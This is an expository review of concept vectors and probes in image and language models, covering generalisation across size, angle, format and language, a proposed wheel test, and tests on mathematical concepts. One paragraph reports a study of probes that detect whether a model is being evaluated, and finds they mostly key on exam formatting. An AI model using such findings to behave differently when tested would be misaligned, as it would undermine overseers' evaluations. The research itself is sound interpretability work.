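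In one CLIP-type network, the averages for different sizes of a simple shape lay almost on a straight line, while those for different orientations formed a gentle curve in a plane. A vector for the shape could in principle ignore both size and orientation, but a classifier needs examples from enough orientations to find such a vector, because two or three neighbouring angles cover little of the curve.

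### More pictures or more varied pictures?

In an earlier paper, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), the same researchers, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, asked how networks come to arrange their activations this way. They trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch to recognise two properties at once, such as a digit and its colour. They controlled how many values each property had and how many combinations the network saw for each value.

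When each property had three values and each value appeared in two combinations, the networks were almost perfect on combinations they had seen but much worse on new ones. Accuracy for coloured digits, for example, dropped by around 78%. More pictures of the same combinations didn't solve this. In a test with one combination per value, accuracy still dropped by 60 to 80% with four times as many pictures.

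Training on more combinations did help. Networks trained on less than about 10% of all combinations did no better than chance on unseen ones. Between 25 and 75%, accuracy was 60 to 80%. Above 75%, accuracy exceeded 90% on most datasets, and sums of separate parts accounted for more than 80% of the variation in the activations. These figures are optimistic because the researchers used the test combinations to select the best version of each network.

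In the middle range, a classifier trained on examples of every combination could already recognise both properties perfectly, but the information it used was not in a form that carried over to new combinations. High accuracy on a balanced test therefore doesn't guarantee that a vector fitted to fewer combinations would work.

Far fewer examples are enough if each activation is an exact sum of parts, one for each value. Uselis and colleagues prove that two combinations per value are then enough to recover a classifier for every combination, provided that the parts for different values are sufficiently independent. When they tested this on networks already trained on large datasets, results exceeded 90% for some properties, but no network was close to perfect on every property. CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2 did best on shape, size and orientation.

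This suggests that someone fitting a wheel vector should add new combinations of size, angle, vehicle and background before adding more side-view photographs of bicycles. It also suggests that better examples may not help if the network was trained on a narrow range of combinations, because it may lack the internal arrangement needed to benefit from them.

### A test for wheels

A computer-graphics program can produce every combination of the properties that Motzkus and colleagues mention. A manageable version would use four values for each:

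| Property | Values |
|---|---|
| Height of the wheel | 2, 3, 4 and 6 cells of the layer's grid |
| Angle | side-on, 30°, 60° and edge-on |
| Vehicle | bicycle, car, plane and office chair |
| Background | road, field, living room and engine room |

This gives 256 combinations, or 25,600 pictures at 100 per combination. The program should show one wheel per picture and put the same wheels on all four vehicles, even if a large wheel looks odd on an office chair. Otherwise, wheel size would again be correlated with vehicle type. The smallest wheels are two grid cells high because missing a wheel that barely shows up on the grid would be weak evidence against a vector. Each picture also needs two matching versions without a wheel, one with the wheel removed and one with a headlight or a dinner plate in its place.

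To test unseen combinations of size and angle, one would omit four combinations from the examples: the smallest wheels seen edge-on, the next size at 60°, the next at 30° and the largest seen side-on. The examples would still cover every size and every angle, but only three quarters of the combinations. Repeating this for the other five pairs of properties would show for which pairs accuracy drops on unseen combinations. The test pictures should also use different wheel designs from the examples.

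The experimenter would fit a CAV, a Pattern-CAV and a Net2Vec vector to the remaining combinations, each with one weight per channel. They would then fit a second set of vectors to the same number of pictures in a more typical mix, mostly side-on views of large wheels on cars and bicycles on roads. The network and the methods stay the same, so comparing the two sets would show the effect of the examples.

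For each test combination, the result would be the share of wheels that score higher than 95% of the pictures without a wheel. A wheel's score is the highest value of $v \cdot a$ at its own positions, and the score of a picture without a wheel is the highest value anywhere in it. This measure applies the same standard to all combinations and avoids the problems of shifted thresholds and of a detector relying on things other than the wheel. A random vector should find about 5% of the wheels or fewer.

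The worst combinations matter more than the average, but some will score low by chance. If a vector really finds 95% of the wheels in every combination, the lowest rate measured across 64 test combinations would be about 90%. A rate of 88% would be no cause for concern, but 60% would be.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The vector finds wheels in new combinations about as well as in familiar ones, and headlights and plates score low | It represents wheels in general, within the range tested |
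| The vector from varied examples succeeds where the one from typical examples fails | The typical example images made the vector narrow |
| One method succeeds where another fails with the same examples | The fitting method made the vector narrow |
| All methods miss edge-on wheels even with all 256 combinations as examples, but a separate vector finds them | The layer represents edge-on wheels in a different direction |
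| Even a separate vector for edge-on wheels fails | The layer has little usable information about them in linear form |

The last two results would count against a single semantic vector in that layer. The experimenter should then repeat the test in later layers, where the network may have combined the different views. A failure could also come from the pictures, since a network trained on photographs may respond strangely to an office chair with a tractor wheel in an engine room. Checking the ordinary combinations separately and photographing a few real wheels on a turntable would help rule this out.

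## Do concept vectors in language models capture a concept's meaning?

Researchers also compute concept vectors for language models, using passages of text as examples instead of pictures. Mathematical concepts allow an especially exact test of these vectors because a definition determines whether something is a group or a metric space, whereas people can disagree about whether an odd-looking object is a wheel.

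### From passages to a vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a list of activations for every token. To make a vector for a concept $c$, a researcher runs passages about it through the model, averages their activations at one layer, and subtracts an average over other passages:

$$v_c = \mu_c - \bar\mu .$$

This is the Pattern-CAV method applied to text instead of images, and it has the same weakness. The researcher must also choose which tokens' activations to use. Some researchers average over the whole passage, while others use only the last token, whose activations can contain information from everything before it.

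Text has no direct counterparts to size, orientation and background, but a vector made from text can depend on wording, format, language or topic. If most of the passages about honesty are courtroom scenes, the vector for "honesty" may partly represent courtrooms. If all the passages are in English, the English cancels out, but the vector may still not work in Chinese.

### A map of mathematical concepts

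*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics* (Gangloff, 2026) tested this kind of vector on 201 mathematical concepts, including 101 structures such as groups, metric spaces and trees. Another language model wrote up to 90 short texts using each concept, varying the field, style and difficulty. Gangloff told it not to name the concept, but 38% of the texts did. Gangloff then ran the texts through four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, recorded the activations at each text's last token, and subtracted the average over all concepts.

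For emotions, researchers usually check a vector by steering, which means adding it to the activations while the model writes. This check worked poorly for mathematics. With prompts such as "How many seconds are in a week?", strong steering shifted the activations of the finished text towards the concept by 0.21 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 for inserting one real sentence about the concept. Yet a second model, acting as judge, detected the inserted sentence but not the steering.

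A vector can represent a concept without making the model write about it, so Gangloff also tested how well the vectors recognise texts. The measure was AUC (the area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen example of the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen non-example. Suppose two abelian groups score 5 and 2, and two non-abelian groups score 4 and 1. The abelian group scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (5 against 4, 5 against 1 and 2 against 1), so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and 1 means that every example scores above every non-example. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a badly placed threshold can't affect it.

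In their best layers, the vectors distinguished texts about their concept from other texts with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.79. Simple statistics of which words appear in a text reached 0.98. Much of this gap comes from reading only the last token, because averaging over all tokens raised the models' AUC to 0.95–0.97.

The harder test was whether the vectors reflect how the concepts relate. A ring is a system in which one can add, subtract and multiply. Every field is a ring, but many rings are not fields, because a field must also allow division by anything except zero. Gangloff drew a graph of such relations, with arrows from each structure to more general ones. Gangloff calls the number of steps between two structures the symmetric part of the graph, because it is the same whichever one you start from. The asymmetric part is the direction of the arrows, which shows which of two concepts includes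 the other.

To look for both parts, Gangloff measured how high texts about one concept score on another concept's vector, relative to that other concept's own texts. Apart from a small correction, this is

$$r(c \to c') = \frac{v_c \cdot v_{c'}}{\|v_{c'}\|^2} .$$

A text about fields is also about rings, but the reverse need not hold, so $r(\text{field} \to \text{ring})$ should be larger than $r(\text{ring} \to \text{field})$. For example, the vectors $(2, 0)$ for "ring" and $(2, 2)$ for "field" would give ratios of 1 and 0.5. The numerator is the same in both directions, so the difference comes entirely from the vectors' lengths, and the test in effect checks whether more specific concepts have longer vectors.

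There was no clear sign of this. The ratio was larger in the expected direction for 54 to 59% of 520 pairs, and the margins of error always included the 50% expected by chance. A structure's texts also scored no higher on a more general structure than on an unrelated one the same number of steps away. The ratio did depend on distance. In one model, the average ratio between a structure and a more general one fell from 0.42 at three steps to 0.26 at five. The vectors thus reflected how far apart two structures were in the graph, but not which was more general. Word statistics showed the same pattern, and once Gangloff removed what word statistics could explain, the vectors no longer reflected distance either.

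### Telling abelian groups from other groups

The membership test checks whether a structure's vector gives higher scores to objects that belong to the structure. Gangloff ran it on two of the models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

One example is the vector for "abelian group". A group is a collection of things that one can combine and whose effects one can undo, and it is abelian if the order of combining never matters. The integers under addition are abelian, since 3 + 5 = 5 + 3. The group $S_3$, the six ways to rearrange three objects, is not abelian. Swapping the first two letters of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, but doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB.

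Texts about the integers (ℤ) should therefore score higher on "abelian group" than texts about $S_3$, but they scored significantly lower. Gangloff attributes this to $S_3$ being the standard first example of a group in which order matters, so texts about it tend to discuss that property. The vector measures whether a text is on the topic of abelian groups, which includes $S_3$ as a counterexample. Negation also made almost no difference: "ℤ is not a field" scored about the same as "ℤ is a field". Image vectors can have a similar problem, as when the vector for "sidewalk" resembled the one for "hedge".

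Gangloff used six such contrasts, each with two closely related objects of which only one belongs to the structure. The concept vectors got at most two right on texts about the objects. A contrast counted as right only if the difference was statistically clear, so this score isn't directly comparable to the three expected from guessing. Across all objects, the average AUC was 0.44 to 0.67, depending on the model, the layer and the kind of text, compared with 0.61 to 0.64 for word statistics.

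### The same model with a different recipe

The models did represent membership. Gangloff trained a probe to tell true statements, such as "ℤ is a group", from false ones, then tested it on structures that its training statements didn't cover, so it couldn't memorise which objects belong to them. The probe still separated true statements from near misses, such as "$S_3$ is an abelian group", with an AUC of about 0.85 in the smaller model and 0.98 in the larger one. But it detects whether a statement is true, so it isn't a vector for any particular structure.

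Gangloff then made two new vectors for each structure, again as differences between averages. One averages statements that an object belongs to the structure, and subtracts the average of the same kind of statement about objects that don't belong. The other uses questions such as "Is $S_3$ an abelian group?" and reads the activations at the object's name. The model hasn't yet received the words "abelian group" at that point, so the activations can only reflect what it has stored about $S_3$. These are the AUCs for the larger model, always leaving out the object being scored when making the new vectors:

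| What the vectors score | Ordinary concept vector | Vector from statements | Vector from questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts about the object | 0.54–0.59 | 0.55–0.76 | 0.73–0.89 |
| Statements that the object belongs | 0.45–0.67 | 0.80–0.91 | 0.66–0.73 |
| The object's name in a question | 0.44–0.52 | 0.60–0.70 | 0.82–0.89 |

A single direction can therefore capture much of a structure's membership. The ordinary vector fails because of two of the three possible causes of a narrow vector, the examples and the fitting method, rather than because of the network. In the new recipes, Gangloff simultaneously changed which texts were averaged, where the activations came from and what was subtracted, so it is unclear which change mattered most.

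Each new vector works best on the kind of text it came from, and neither got more than two of the six contrasts right on texts about the objects. A vector can reach an AUC of 0.85 by getting many easy comparisons right and still fail on the closest pairs.

### Changing the format or the language

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested whether vectors for the same concept are similar across prompt formats. They used seven relations between words, such as antonyms and causes, in four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt gave a few example pairs for a relation, such as "hot" and "cold", followed by a new word for the model to pair. The prompts were written in English, in French or Spanish, or as multiple-choice questions in English.

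These vectors are sums of the outputs of a few attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens, rather than differences between averages. One kind, called function vectors, comes from the heads with the greatest effect on the answer. Function vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly perpendicular to those from multiple-choice prompts for the same relation. Opiełka and colleagues also made a second kind from heads whose outputs for the same relation were similar across all formats.

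They added both kinds of vector for "antonym" to a model that had to complete the word "salty":

| Format the vector came from | Effect of the function vector | Effect of the second kind |
|---|---|---|
| English | "sweet" rose by 56 points | "sweet" rose by 49 points |
| French | French antonyms rose most | "sweet" rose by 54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket rose by 53 points | "sweet" rose by 35 points |

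The numbers are percentage points of probability. The model therefore has a representation of "antonym" that is less tied to format, even though the heads that most affect its answers don't supply it. The researchers had chosen the second set of heads for agreeing across these formats, which explains some of this consistency. The second kind of vector also had little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation.

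The choice of training examples can make probes depend on format in the same way. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested or is helping a user. Such probes usually learn from exam-style questions and casual requests, so they can succeed by recognising the exam layout. When Devbunova had users' requests rewritten in exam format, a standard probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. Giving the requests a formal tone without the exam layout had almost no effect.

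Devbunova then trained a probe on both purposes in both formats, and the error on rewritten requests fell to 7.2%. This is the text equivalent of fitting an image vector on random backgrounds, and it also shows that the narrower examples caused much of the problem. However, the casual "test" prompts were opening lines from a collection of dialogues, and the new probe had trained on all four collections, so it may partly have learned to recognise each collection rather than a prompt's purpose.

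Vectors made from varied examples carry over well to a new language. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) made vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception. Language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, in five languages and ten genres. Each story was matched with one from the opposite side that started from the same situation, so that most other differences would cancel out.

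The researchers left out one language at a time and made vectors from the other four. In three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, these vectors separated the two sides in the missing language with a median AUC of 0.997 to 0.999. Their cosine similarity to vectors made from the missing language alone was about 0.95. The experiment doesn't show whether a vector made only from English would do as well. Concept vectors also worked less well on real text than on stories written on request. When Scherbakov and colleagues searched chat logs and web pages for the highest-scoring passages, a judge model found the intended concept in about half of them.

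They also found that a vector can classify well even when its direction still depends heavily on which stories were used to make it. With eight stories per side, the median AUC was already 0.81 to 0.93, but two vectors made from separate sets of stories had a cosine similarity of 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories, the similarity exceeded 0.9.

In some cases the problem seems to lie in the network itself. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested how well the activations of ten language models separate true statements from false ones. They added typos, changed the word order, negated the statements or translated them into French and Spanish. Separation got worse as the text became less like typical training data. The researchers trained new probes on the altered text, so a difference in style between training and test statements can't explain the decline. The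 alterations may explain some of it, since heavy typos and automatic translation can obscure what a statement means.

### How far the comparison with images holds

Concept vectors for text, like those for images, can capture other features that appear alongside the concept in the examples. More varied examples reduce this problem for both.

The failure on membership carries over less directly to image vectors. A picture of a wheel contains a wheel, but a text about abelian groups may mostly discuss groups that aren't abelian, so the poor scores of ordinary mathematical vectors are weak evidence about vectors for wheels. The vector from questions is built more like an image vector, because it averages over objects that belong to the concept and subtracts objects that don't.

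Language models also show little sign of organising categories around typical members as people do. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 models with psychologists' ratings of 1,049 items, such as how typical a robin is as a bird. When the researchers grouped the models' representations of these words, the results broadly matched human categories. But the representations correlated only weakly with how typical people found each item, below 0.2 for most models. The test used single words, so a vector averaged from passages could still favour the kinds of example that dominate those passages.

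Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, made vectors for six emotions in three vision-language models, one set from stories and one from pictures. Text and image vectors for the same emotion had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31. Yet adding either vector to the activations for a photograph of a face changed the emotion the model reported in much the same way.

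Two vectors with a low cosine can still have a shared effect on the answer. For example, if two vectors of length 1 each have a component of 0.5 along the same direction and are otherwise perpendicular, their cosine is only 0.25, but the shared component may be the part that affects the answer.

Xing and colleagues found that the choice of examples affected the emotion vectors more than the choice of model did. They measured how similarly two sets of vectors arranged the six emotions. The median correlation was 0.95 between different models using the same examples, but 0.66 between different examples in the same model. For instance, disgust was closer to happiness in vectors from one collection of real faces, but more often closer to anger in vectors from another.
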